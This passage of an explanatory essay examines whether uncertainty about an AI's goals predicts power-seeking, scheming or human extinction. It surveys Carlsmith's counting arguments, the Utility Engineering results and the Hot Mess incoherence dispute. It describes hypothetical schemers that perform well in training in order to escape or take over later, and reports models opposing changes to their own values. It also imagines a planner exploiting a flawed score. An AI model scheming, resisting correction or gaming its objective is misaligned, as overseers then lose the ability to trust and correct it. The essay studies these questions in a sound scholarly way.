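One reader objected to the assumption that Sia's opinions of different worlds are unrelated, arguing that similar worlds should have similar values. This matters even with three endings. If B and C differ only in a detail that the agent never cares about, they always have the same utility, and the agent keeps its choice open with a probability of 1/2 instead of 2/3. Gallow agreed in an online discussion that his distribution over desires is the natural place to object, and asked critics which one they would use instead. Choosing a distribution raises the earlier problem of choosing a list, this time for goals.

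### How much power can predict

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) found little in the theorems of Turner and others to support worries about an AI catastrophe. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tried to keep what was right in the idea that agents seek power by default while making fewer assumptions.

Tarsney's "random agent" maximises expected utility. The observer knows only that any outcome is as likely as any other to get a particular utility, that no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities are independent. He defines power as the range of probabilities an agent could give to the possible outcomes. One position clearly confers more power than another if the agent could do everything there that it could do in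 the other position, and something more.

An agent with a randomly chosen goal is more likely than not to choose the more powerful of two positions. If that position gives the agent more options of every kind, as a large supply of money or energy might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept some risk to get there.

This seems to put survival back on the list, since a living agent could do nothing and so produce whatever would happen if it were dead. Tarsney acknowledged that this is somewhat idealised. Gallow's Sia might distinguish being alive and idle from being dead, and might prefer to be dead. So the disagreement about survival depends partly on how finely the observer distinguishes outcomes.

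Real options are rarely so easy to rank, because most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank all situations and also correctly predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses a choice like this one, which has ten possible outcomes. One button lets the agent remove one outcome it dislikes and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets the agent raise the probability of one outcome it likes to 1/4 and leaves the other nine at 1/12 each.

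An agent that is easy to please gives nine outcomes a utility of 1 and one outcome 0. Its expected utility is 1 if it presses the button that removes the bad outcome, and 11/12 if it presses the button that makes one outcome more likely. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. Its expected utility is 1/4 if it makes the good outcome more likely, and only 1/9 if it removes a bad one. An observer can predict which button each agent will press without knowing which outcome stands out for it, but needs to know how demanding the agent's goal is.

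Tarsney expected power to be a better guide to behaviour when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most goals would give an agent reason to seek such power, unless it already expects to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to try. He thought instrumental convergence might predict relatively little in a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and no agent can hope to control everything. He did not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be random.

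### Whether the ending can be foreseen

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that nobody can foresee the path superhuman AI would take, but that people can foresee that it would end in human extinction. Similarly, someone can predict that a weak player will lose to Deep Blue without predicting its moves.

In chess, the forecast depends on knowing that the player's goal is to win. Yudkowsky and Soares did not claim to know what a superhuman AI would want, and expected training to give it strange goals that nobody had chosen. Their forecast depends instead on the claims that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and remove threats, and that hardly any of its possible goals would be best served by a world that still has people in it.

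Averaging over goals can support the first claim, because it can reveal a first step that many goals share. It does not favour any one ending, and in the three-ending example all three remain equally likely. But extinction is a feature that many different endings share, rather than a single ending, and an observer can be confident of such a feature without knowing which ending will occur.

How confidently an observer can predict the outcome depends on what goals the AI is likely to have. Suppose the observer lists 100 endings, people survive in one of them, and the AI is equally likely to want any of the 100 and able to get it. The probability of survival is then 1 per cent. If the observer instead gives half the weight to goals that favour survival and spreads the other half evenly over the 100 endings, the probability rises to 50.5 per cent, although the AI is just as capable. The comparison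 with chess supports the claim that a very capable agent will get what it wants, but the forecast of extinction also depends on what the agent wants, and chess provides no evidence about that.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes even the claim about power. It argues that showing power would help an agent achieve its goals doesn't show that the agent will pursue it, because agents have several goals and aren't always willing to sacrifice the rest for one of them. An argument for catastrophe must therefore show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity to gain power. Gallow similarly observed that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but that he is very unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take.

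This objection is stronger for some goals than for others. Suppose an agent can settle for one outcome now, or try to reach a position from which it could choose any of 100 others. If the attempt fails, the agent gets the worst possible outcome, with a utility of 0. The probability that it makes the attempt depends on the risk of failure and on how its utilities are distributed.

| The agent's utilities for the 101 endings | 10% risk of failure | 50% risk of failure |
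|---|---|---|
| One ending is worth 1, the rest 0 | 99% | 99% |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 89% | 50% |
| One ending is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1% | 1% |

In every row, the observer is equally ignorant about which endings the agent prefers. An agent that cares about only one thing will almost always gamble, even at a 50 per cent risk. An agent that would be content with nearly any future almost never gambles, even though the more powerful position offers it 100 times as many endings. The critic's objection is strongest against agents that are this easily satisfied, but the argument for catastrophe depends on agents much closer to the single-minded kind.

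## Counting possible goals

Some people start from the same ignorance and conclude that catastrophe is almost certain. They reason that if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that hardly any possible goal favours a world with people in it, someone with no idea which goal an AI will have should expect extinction. They give every possibility on a list the same probability, as do people who claim a 50/50 chance. The 50/50 list has two entries, "survive" and "die out", whereas this one has an entry for each possible goal or arrangement of the world.

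### Choosing what to be ignorant about

Yudkowsky defended this way of thinking in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel argued that anyone predicting something as extreme as human extinction has to show that their theory greatly improves their ability to forecast. Yudkowsky replied that what matters is "knowing the space in which to be maximum entropy", that is, knowing which possibilities to treat as equally likely. When people claim to be very unsure about the future, he might ask whether they think all arrangements of the solar system's molecules are equally likely. Almost none of those arrangements contain humans, so anyone who is unsure in that sense should be nearly certain that everyone will die.

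Yudkowsky added that the situation is "not actually that bad" and that he was only illustrating a point. The list of molecular arrangements can't support a forecast about AI, because it gives the same near-certainty of extinction for any day before AI existed. Patel objected that the arrangements aren't equally likely, and later said that he expects things to stay as they are unless there is a very good reason to think otherwise.

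Yudkowsky then switched to a list of things a powerful system might maximise. AI matters in this version of the argument, because a powerful optimiser could rearrange matter that would otherwise have stayed where it was. But the forecast now depends on how training selects from the list. Patel pointed out that we know what data developers use and what score they train the system to improve. Yudkowsky answered that evolution selected humans for reproduction, and they ended up wanting things like ice cream. He admitted that this left him guessing, and said that aliens who had watched 10,000 planets build AI could predict the results of training much more narrowly.

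He also compared his critics to people who think they have an even chance of winning the lottery because they will either win or lose. In a draw of six numbers from 49, there are 13,983,816 possible combinations, so one ticket has about a 1 in 14 million chance of winning. We can trust that figure because we know how the machine works, and its makers designed it to favour no combination. AI developers, however, train a system to make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. The lottery is a good model for an AI's goals only if training fails to favour any of them.

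### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

A better argument counts only the goals that would lead an AI to perform well in training. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines this argument in detail. It defines a schemer as an AI that understands its training and performs well in it to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model whose goal is to collect coins will score well, and so will one whose goal is the reward itself or something that nearly always comes with the coins. A schemer will also score well, because it collects coins so that its developers will leave it alone until it can pursue its real goal. That goal could be almost anything, as long as it is long-term and scheming is a good way to achieve it. Non-schemers need much more specific goals to score well, so there are more possible schemers than non-schemers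 that do well in training.

Carlsmith used the name "strict counting argument" for the inference from there that training will probably produce a schemer. He didn't endorse it, because it assumes that training is equally likely to produce any of the high-scoring models. Developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to improve its score and might favour one kind of model over another. He noted that building a car isn't very difficult even though most arrangements of car parts aren't a car.

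To show how much selection can achieve, he imagined $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If each training step can halve the number of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to offset that ratio. He had heard informally that training a very large model might take more than a million steps.

Carlsmith made up the ratio, and extra steps of gradient descent won't separate schemers from non-schemers if the two score equally well and are alike in everything else that training favours. He thought they probably do differ, because a schemer has to spend effort working out how good performance serves its plans and looking for chances to escape, and that effort may lower its score.

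Carlsmith did give weight to the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid schemers. The number of possible goals makes scheming more plausible, but he did not convert it directly into a probability.

He later illustrated this with a man called Bob, who went to a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican and one Indian. If every restaurant is equally likely, there is a 91 per cent chance that Bob ate Chinese food. If every cuisine is equally likely, the chance is 33 per cent. Someone who finds both ways of counting equally reasonable might average the two figures and say 62 per cent. Carlsmith gave no exact figure and called the right probability "hefty".

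Carlsmith described the hazy argument as unprincipled and informal, and worried that he might find it convincing because people around him took scheming seriously. After weighing other considerations, he put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent. That figure assumes that developers use standard methods to train an AI that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands its situation.

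### The parallel argument about memorising

Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right but does badly on new ones. Far more functions do this than fit both the training examples and the new ones, so by the strict counting argument, training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

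One of their examples is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The network saw 992 problems in training, which leaves the answers to the other 99,999,008 open, so the number of functions that fit the training data perfectly is

$$19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008}\approx 2.75\times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}.$$

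A function drawn at random from these would get only about 5,000 of the remaining problems right, or 0.005 per cent. Roughly 1 in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$ of the functions would get more than half of the problems right. Yet networks trained on this task learn to solve problems they haven't seen. Wider networks can represent more of the bad functions, but they usually do better on new examples, and never worse, if the training settings are adjusted properly for their size.

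Neural networks can represent functions that fit their training examples but fail on new ones. Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training some networks to get their training examples right and a separate set of examples wrong. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored below 53 per cent on new ones, where guessing would score 50. Many of them had parameters close to those of a normally trained network, which scored 98.5 per cent, so ordinary training finds a good solution even though it passes close to many bad ones.

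Belrose and Pope blamed both counting arguments on the principle of indifference. They argued that the principle works for coins and dice only because people make them to land evenly, and that in general its answers depend on how someone divides the possibilities. Huemer's restriction might still allow equal probabilities for goals if goals explain an AI's behaviour. Belrose and Pope rejected this too, arguing that a trained network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that people may then describe the resulting behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. Since the behaviour comes before the goal in this account, they thought it was wrong to apply indifference to a list of goals.

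Belrose and Pope argued that this holds even for a system with an explicit internal objective. A hospital program might, for example, ask a language model for $N$ operating plans, score each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and pick the one with the lowest score. With a very large $N$, it might tell staff to clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate, a useless plan that exploits a flaw in the scoring. They saw no reason for the program to start blackmailing the hospital's managers, though that might also prevent lawsuits.

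Carlsmith disagreed about goals. Someone who wants to go to New York and buys a plane ticket has a goal in mind that explains the purchase. He argued that if an AI plans in the same way, its goals are real enough for us to ask whether it would scheme. This seems right for such an AI, but part of the dispute is whether training will produce one.

Belrose and Pope concluded that the probability of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their argument against the principle of indifference can't justify so low a figure. If counting is no guide, the number of possible schemers gives no reason to expect either a schemer or a non-schemer. The 0.1 per cent has to come from evidence about what training favours, which they covered only briefly. They noted, for example, that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little. A schemer,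 by contrast, would need to change its behaviour dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it could now escape.

### What a test score leaves open

Carlsmith answered the overfitting argument by asking what someone should have expected before anyone had trained a network. Without evidence either way, he would have given overfitting a substantial probability, and he did not think that unreasonable. In his example, Bob's town has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that Bob went golfing. We would reasonably have guessed the cinema and been wrong, but we learn little from that about where he eats. If we learned instead that Bob had gone out of his way to find Mexican food in another town full of Chinese restaurants, we should revise our guess about his dinner.

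The success of neural networks is evidence against scheming only if it shows that training has a bias that also makes schemers less likely. Carlsmith said he hadn't yet heard a good account of what that bias would be. He also doubted that indifference applies only to things people have built to be random. For example, if we know only that one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, we may be inclined to give each resident a probability of about 1 in 1,000, even though nobody designed the town as a lottery.

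The two counting arguments also differ in what testing can detect. Developers can detect an overfitted network by testing it on new problems, which it will get wrong, but a schemer would get them right. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that for a sufficiently capable AI, every goal is compatible with good performance in training, because the best way to achieve any goal is to scheme and give the right answers. Good results on new problems then show that the AI has learned the task, but not why it does the task. Byrnes agreed that counting provides negligible evidence for catastrophe if scheming is unrealistic for other reasons, such as an AI's lack of ability.

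Langosco and colleagues trained a program on video game levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand edge, and it learned to go right instead of learning to collect the coin. Testing it on more levels of the same kind would not have revealed the difference. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem, even though countless stranger goals would also have fitted the new levels. Counting those goals would have made this easy repair look almost impossible. The program was too simple to scheme, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same repair would work on an AI that could recognise the altered levels as training.

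Others defended counting but counted something different. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that more settings of a network's internal numbers produce a simple function than a complicated one. Suppose a machine has ten switches. A function that needs three of them in particular positions leaves seven free, so $2^7=128$ settings produce it. Only one setting produces a function that needs all ten in particular positions. If all settings are equally likely, the simple function is 128 times as likely as the complicated one. A rule for addition is much simpler than a table of 100 million arbitrary answers, so counting settings can predict that networks learn to add.

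A simplicity-weighted count escapes the overfitting objection by giving up equal probabilities for functions, and would give them up for goals too. One reader asked what the counting still adds once some possibilities are much more probable than others. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be about 95 per cent confident that its chance of heads is between 57 and 63 per cent. It is also unclear whether a simplicity-weighted count favours schemers. They can have very simple goals, but need extra reasoning to pursue them, and Carlsmith guessed that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of simpler goals.

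### Whether every list gives the same answer

The argument resumed online in May 2026, when a critic compared counting goals to drawing a map. The Mercator projection makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa, though Africa is about 14 times as large. The critic argued that reducing a complicated mind to an entry on a list of goals can similarly distort how common each kind of mind appears to be, and can do so badly. The critic thought that an AI's goals have no single distribution until someone describes the process that produces them, just as Bertrand's chord problem has no single answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord.

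A defender of counting replied that the choice of list hardly matters, because there are many ways to list possible minds and almost none of them give a large share to minds that value human happiness. The critic called this "a counting argument about counting arguments". That seems a fair complaint, since "almost none" means little without a way to decide how much weight each list should get.

Agreement between lists can still be informative if people have independent reasons for choosing them. But it doesn't make survival as unlikely as it is on most of the lists. Suppose someone considers ten lists equally reasonable. Survival has a probability of one in a million on nine of them and 50 per cent on the tenth. The average is 5 per cent, almost all of it from the tenth list. For the average to be about two in a million, this person would have to be almost certain that the tenth list is wrong,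 giving it a weight of only about 1 in 500,000.

There is at least one plausible candidate for the tenth list. In the 2023 interview, Patel suggested that an AI trained on human writing might start with something like human psychology. A list of the characters such a system could have learned from that writing would include many who care whether humanity survives. Yudkowsky objected that an actor doesn't become the character they play, and that a system trained to predict everyone's writing is unlike any one person. His objection is a reason to give this list less weight, but it concerns how training works, not how many goals are possible.

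The defender tried a more concrete list, every way of setting the internal numbers of an enormous network. Some of these settings would produce a superintelligence, and a tiny fraction of those would be friendly. The critic replied that of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs, since most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Yet evolution has produced plenty of intelligent animals with legs. The critic thought we don't know how hard it is to design a training process that selects for not killing us as strongly as evolution selected for legs.

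By the end, the critic accepted that counting provides some evidence, and the defender agreed that almost all the work is in finding out how training changes the starting probabilities. The defender illustrated this with numbers, warning that they were the first to come to mind. The defender's estimate of the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly was astronomically small, but it rose to about 20 per cent after training on text and perhaps 50 per cent after further training. So the count may have little influence on the final estimate, even for someone who believes in counting.

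### What trained models prefer

If training spread goals evenly over a huge range, separately trained models would rarely want the same things. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for the preferences of 23 language models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. In their formula, outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ with random variation $\sigma_x$. The gap between two outcomes, measured against the variation in both, is

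$$d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The model then picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\Phi(d)$, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $d$. If $x$ is one unit better on average and both variations are 1, the model picks $x$ about 76 per cent of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted this formula better and contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Larger models' utilities were also more alike, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that this happens because developers train the models on overlapping text, but they did not test this.

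This is evidence against an even spread of goals, but it doesn't show that the goals are good. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force, which is reassuring, but also more opposed to having their values changed. If these answers reflect real goals, training favours some goals over others but doesn't reliably produce the ones developers intended.

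A model's answers to survey questions may not reflect goals at all. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of words, without changing what any question meant. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

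Khan and colleagues also reported that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not hold up when models could say they were indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked option A would have looked undecided. But they required a choice every time, which can make a slight leaning look like a firm preference.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar ran a more recent test in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. To test this, they took 100 of the outcomes in *Utility Engineering* and wrote six variations of each, three better and three worse. They compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes and counted how often a model's preference never fell as the outcome improved. The table gives their results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without time to reason before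 answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made every model more consistent, but the largest model was less consistent than the middle one. The test is strict because a single small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. If a model's preferences had no connection with the improvements and never tied, it would pass only once in 5,040 comparisons on average. The test is lenient in one way, since a model that ignores the improvements and picks the same outcome every time still passes. The results suggest that these models have preferences, though less orderly ones than Mazeika and colleagues described.

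Preferences also depend on where people use a model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the deployment context changes how models rank countries. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes treating a model as a diverse population instead of a single individual. On that view, training gives a model a central tendency, and the context and the model's reasoning determine which values it expresses on a particular occasion. This makes it hard to list one goal per model, because the same model could belong in several places on the list. But given the gains from reasoning in the GPT-5.4 tests, models that think for longer might have steadier goals.

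None of these surveys can rule out scheming, because a schemer would give whatever answers served its plans. Mazeika and colleagues found that they could predict some models' preferences from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models. But they trained their predictor on the preferences each model stated, so it could miss a goal the model was hiding.

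## When the behaviour or its effects really are random

So far, most of the uncertainty has come from what the observer didn't know. Kasparov knew which move he was about to play, and the driver knew the way to the airport. But some behaviour would be uncertain even to someone who knew a system's goal, abilities and beliefs. A system may deliberately choose at random, it may answer the same question differently each time, or its surroundings may magnify tiny disturbances until they determine the result. Even then, step 4 needs a further argument, because random outcomes can have unequal probabilities, as they do with a loaded die.

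### Choosing at random on purpose

Anyone who plays rock-paper-scissors in a pattern will lose to an opponent who spots it. The only strategy that no opponent can exploit is to choose at random, with a probability of 1/3 for each option. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and the players are in equilibrium when both use it. The probabilities are equal because, under the rules, each option beats one other and loses to one other for the same stakes.

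Now suppose that a win with rock pays double, so the loser hands over 2 points instead of 1. If a player picks rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, an opponent gains on average

$$2s-p \text{ with rock},\qquad r-s \text{ with paper},\qquad p-2r \text{ with scissors.}$$

The player is safe only if none of these is above zero, which requires $p\ge 2s$, $s\ge r$ and $2r\ge p$. Together they give $p\ge 2s\ge 2r\ge p$, so $p$, $2s$ and $2r$ must be equal. The safe plan is to play rock with probability 1/4, paper with probability 1/2 and scissors with probability 1/4.

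Doubling the points for a win with rock in rock-paper-scissors makes a careful player use rock less often, because opponents are also tempted to play it and paper beats it. A player who still chose each move a third of the time would lose an average of a third of a point per round to an opponent who always played rock. If a win with rock paid 10 points, the safe plan would be to play paper ten times in twelve and rock and scissors once each. An observer who knew the rules could then predict the next move 83 per cent of the time by guessing paper, even though the player picks at random and is trying to be unpredictable.

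A player who randomises well still leaves out bad options. Under standard decision theory, an agent may randomise only between options it rates equally highly, and in equilibrium every option a player uses does equally well on average. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth option that lost to the other three, a careful player would never pick it. In chess, where both players can see the whole position, the best play never requires chance.

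A strong player also has reason to stop randomising when an opponent is predictable. Suppose that, under the ordinary rules of rock-paper-scissors, an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two options a quarter of the time each. Playing paper every round then wins an average of a quarter of a point per round, while the equilibrium plan averages zero. So a system that is much better than people at spotting patterns might randomise less against people than against an equal.

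Other systems use chance inside a calculation. *Why Be Random?*, a philosophy paper, notes that engineers routinely add random noise to their algorithms, which often improves them. AlphaZero, for example, randomises which moves it explores when choosing what to play. A standard test for whether a number is prime checks it using other numbers chosen at random. A number that isn't prime passes each trial with a probability of at most 1/4, so it passes 20 trials less than once in a trillion times. The program's answer is therefore almost certain to be right, even though nobody can predict which numbers it will try.

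### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

Chance can also make a system inconsistent when consistency would serve it better. Two kitchen scales show how to measure this. With a 1,000-gram bag of flour, one always reads 1,030 grams, while the other reads 970 half the time and 1,030 the other half. Both are always 30 grams out, so both have an average squared error of 900. But one scale makes a consistent mistake, which statisticians call bias, and the other makes an inconsistent one, which they measure as variance. If $x$ is a reading, $\bar{x}$ the average reading and $t$ the true weight, then

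$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(x-t)^2]}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{(\bar{x}-t)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(x-\bar{x})^2]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is zero for the scale that always reads 1,030 and 100 per cent for the one that alternates.

An incoherence of 100 per cent doesn't mean that all readings are equally likely. If a scale's readings of a 1,000-gram weight follow a bell curve centred on 1,000, with a standard deviation of 30, its incoherence is 100 per cent, but about 95 per cent of its readings fall between 940 and 1,060. A broken scale that shows every number from 0 to 2,000 equally often also has an incoherence of 100 per cent, because its average is right. Only 6 per cent of its readings fall in that range, and its variance is about 370 times as large. Incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from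 variance, so it can be 100 per cent whether the spread is small or huge.

### Measuring inconsistency in language models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this split to language models. They asked each model the same question at least 30 times and compared its answers. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). All date from 2025 or earlier, and far more capable models have since been released. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general knowledge questions, 500 real software problems and questions about AI safety. On one question about being disconnected, which the researchers chose as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt.

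For the software problems, the measure has a simple meaning. Suppose a model's code passes a certain test with probability $q$. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the squared bias is $(1-q)^2$ and the variance is $q(1-q)$. The incoherence is therefore

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{(1-q)^2+q(1-q)}=q.$$

On a single test, incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that passes half the time has an incoherence of 50 per cent, and one that passes nine times in ten has 90 per cent. For a problem with many tests, incoherence is the probability that, if we pick one of the model's failures at random, another attempt would pass that test.

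The multiple-choice questions were scored with a logarithmic penalty, similar to the measure of surprise introduced earlier, so their figures don't translate as neatly. If a model always put all its confidence in one of four options, chosen at random, its incoherence would be about 93 per cent. If it put all its confidence in the right option nine times in ten, the figure would be almost 100 per cent. Again, a high figure is consistent with both a model that guesses and one that is nearly always right, and only their accuracy distinguishes them.

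Hägele and colleagues' clearest finding was that errors were more inconsistent on questions the models reasoned about for longer. On software problems, errors were also more inconsistent when the models took more actions. The pattern appeared in every task and every leading model they tested, although its strength varied. On the software problems, o3-mini's incoherence started lowest but rose most steeply.

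Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer half had much higher incoherence, though it was about as accurate. But raising the models' reasoning settings slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a symptom, since a model that loses track of a problem could both write more and reach a different answer each time.

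Averaging several answers helped more. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups. The average of 32 answers had about 1/32 of the variance of a single answer, but the same bias. They warned that an agent can rarely do this in the real world, where it often can't undo an action and try again.

### Whether larger models are more consistent

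Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but larger versions of Meta's Llama 3 were not less consistent than smaller ones on the hardest questions. How long a model reasoned predicted incoherence better than its size did.

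In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point, and bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

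This variance came from the 4,096 different starting points. The networks always chose the most likely next symbol, so someone who had a network and knew its starting point could have calculated exactly where it would finish. Variance in a system's results therefore doesn't always mean that the system behaves randomly.

The project grew out of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, an essay by one of its authors, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023). He suggested that smarter entities tend to be less coherent, and that building very capable AI is therefore unlikely to result in superhuman pursuit of an unintended goal. He surveyed 15 people, none of whom knew the hypothesis. Four of them listed 60 entities between them, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked these by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by how well a single,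 consistent goal explains their behaviour. The entities ranked as more intelligent also tended to be ranked as less coherent.

These rankings are the opinions of eleven people. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* says Sohl-Dickstein sent the survey to his friends, and it calls his arguments reasonable but too weak to support his conclusions. Something can also have low coherence in this sense and still be very powerful. A participant in a later discussion observed that Google is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, but far more capable. An organisation with many goals may be good at achieving each of them.

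### The dispute over "The Hot Mess of AI"

Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently rather than in pursuit of a stable goal. They expected such failures to resemble industrial accidents. In their accompanying blog post, they gave the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

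In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic writing as RobertM objected that the incoherence measure gives little information about danger. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an incoherence of almost 100 per cent while making hardly any errors, whereas a broken model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the first model would still be reassuring, because any unintended goal it pursued would be unlikely to stay the same across copies or over time.

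They also disagreed about schemers, AIs that behave well in training in order to gain power later. RobertM argued that a schemer could look friendly but incoherent while researchers were measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer's failures count as bias, since it consistently brings about something its developers don't want. Both can be right, because the definition classifies a schemer's takeover as bias, but researchers can only count the errors a model makes during an experiment. A schemer would wait until afterwards to take over.

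RobertM thought the paper's abstract emphasised the wrong results, because larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most experiments. Sohl-Dickstein said this depends on how you weigh the experiments, and that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings. But those two were the survey and the bowl experiment, which are the furthest from a modern AI system. The results for language models were mixed, and the revised blog post describes the relationship as inconsistent.

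Another dispute resembled the one about counting goals. The paper argues that systems which optimise something are a vanishingly small part of all systems that change over time, so nobody should expect an AI to become one without considerable effort. RobertM quoted Claude's reply that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English. Developers don't pick systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the comparison and said it was his point, because developers have to work hard for every useful property. That is fair, but it doesn't show that making an AI consistent will take more work than giving it the right goal.

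Critics also doubted the finding on length. According to *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, the paper's experiments are not enough to establish its conclusion. One of RobertM's readers thought the result was obvious, because harder tasks cause more mistakes and there is no reason for deliberate misbehaviour to increase with them. But greater difficulty does not necessarily raise incoherence. If a software problem is so hard that a model's code fails every test on every attempt, the model's incoherence on that problem is zero. For software problems, the finding suggests that failures on longer tasks are more often failures the same model might have avoided on another attempt.

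Somebody else pointed out that randomising is sometimes the best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the definition could make an excellent player look incoherent. This would happen if a researcher marked one move as correct and the rest as errors. The measure needs a target, and a single move is the wrong target for that game.

After these exchanges, the researchers revised the paper and the blog post. They now use "error-incoherence" and state that it covers only the make-up of a model's errors, not how many it makes. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, saying they had put it together too hastily. *From drift to hot mess failures*, a later post, attributes much of the argument to the word "coherence", which has several meanings, only one of which the paper studied.

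### Surroundings that magnify small errors

Even a perfectly consistent system can have unpredictable effects if its surroundings magnify small differences. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) uses pinball to argue that some predictions are impossible for an "arbitrary intelligence", however powerful. Readers of Yudkowsky have also brought up pinball, as an example of a process with a predictable end.

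He simplified the game to three round discs on a flat, frictionless board, with a ball bouncing between them. The aim is to keep the ball there as long as possible. Suppose two balls approach a disc of radius $R$ along parallel paths a tiny distance $d$ apart. They hit the disc at slightly different points, where its surface faces in slightly different directions. The directions differ by an angle of at least $d/R$, and the bounce doubles this. By the time the balls have travelled a distance $L$ to the next disc, they are at least

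$$\frac{2L}{R}\,d$$

apart. With $R=2$ cm and $L=5$ cm, the gap grows at least fivefold with each bounce. Twelve bounces multiply it by $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, which turns the width of an atom into 2.4 cm. That is more than a disc's radius, so one ball could hit the centre of a disc while the other missed it.

Better equipment helps little. If someone can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error exceeds the disc's radius on the fourth bounce. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within about the width of an atom, delays this only until the twelfth. Heninger argued that quantum mechanics rules out doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

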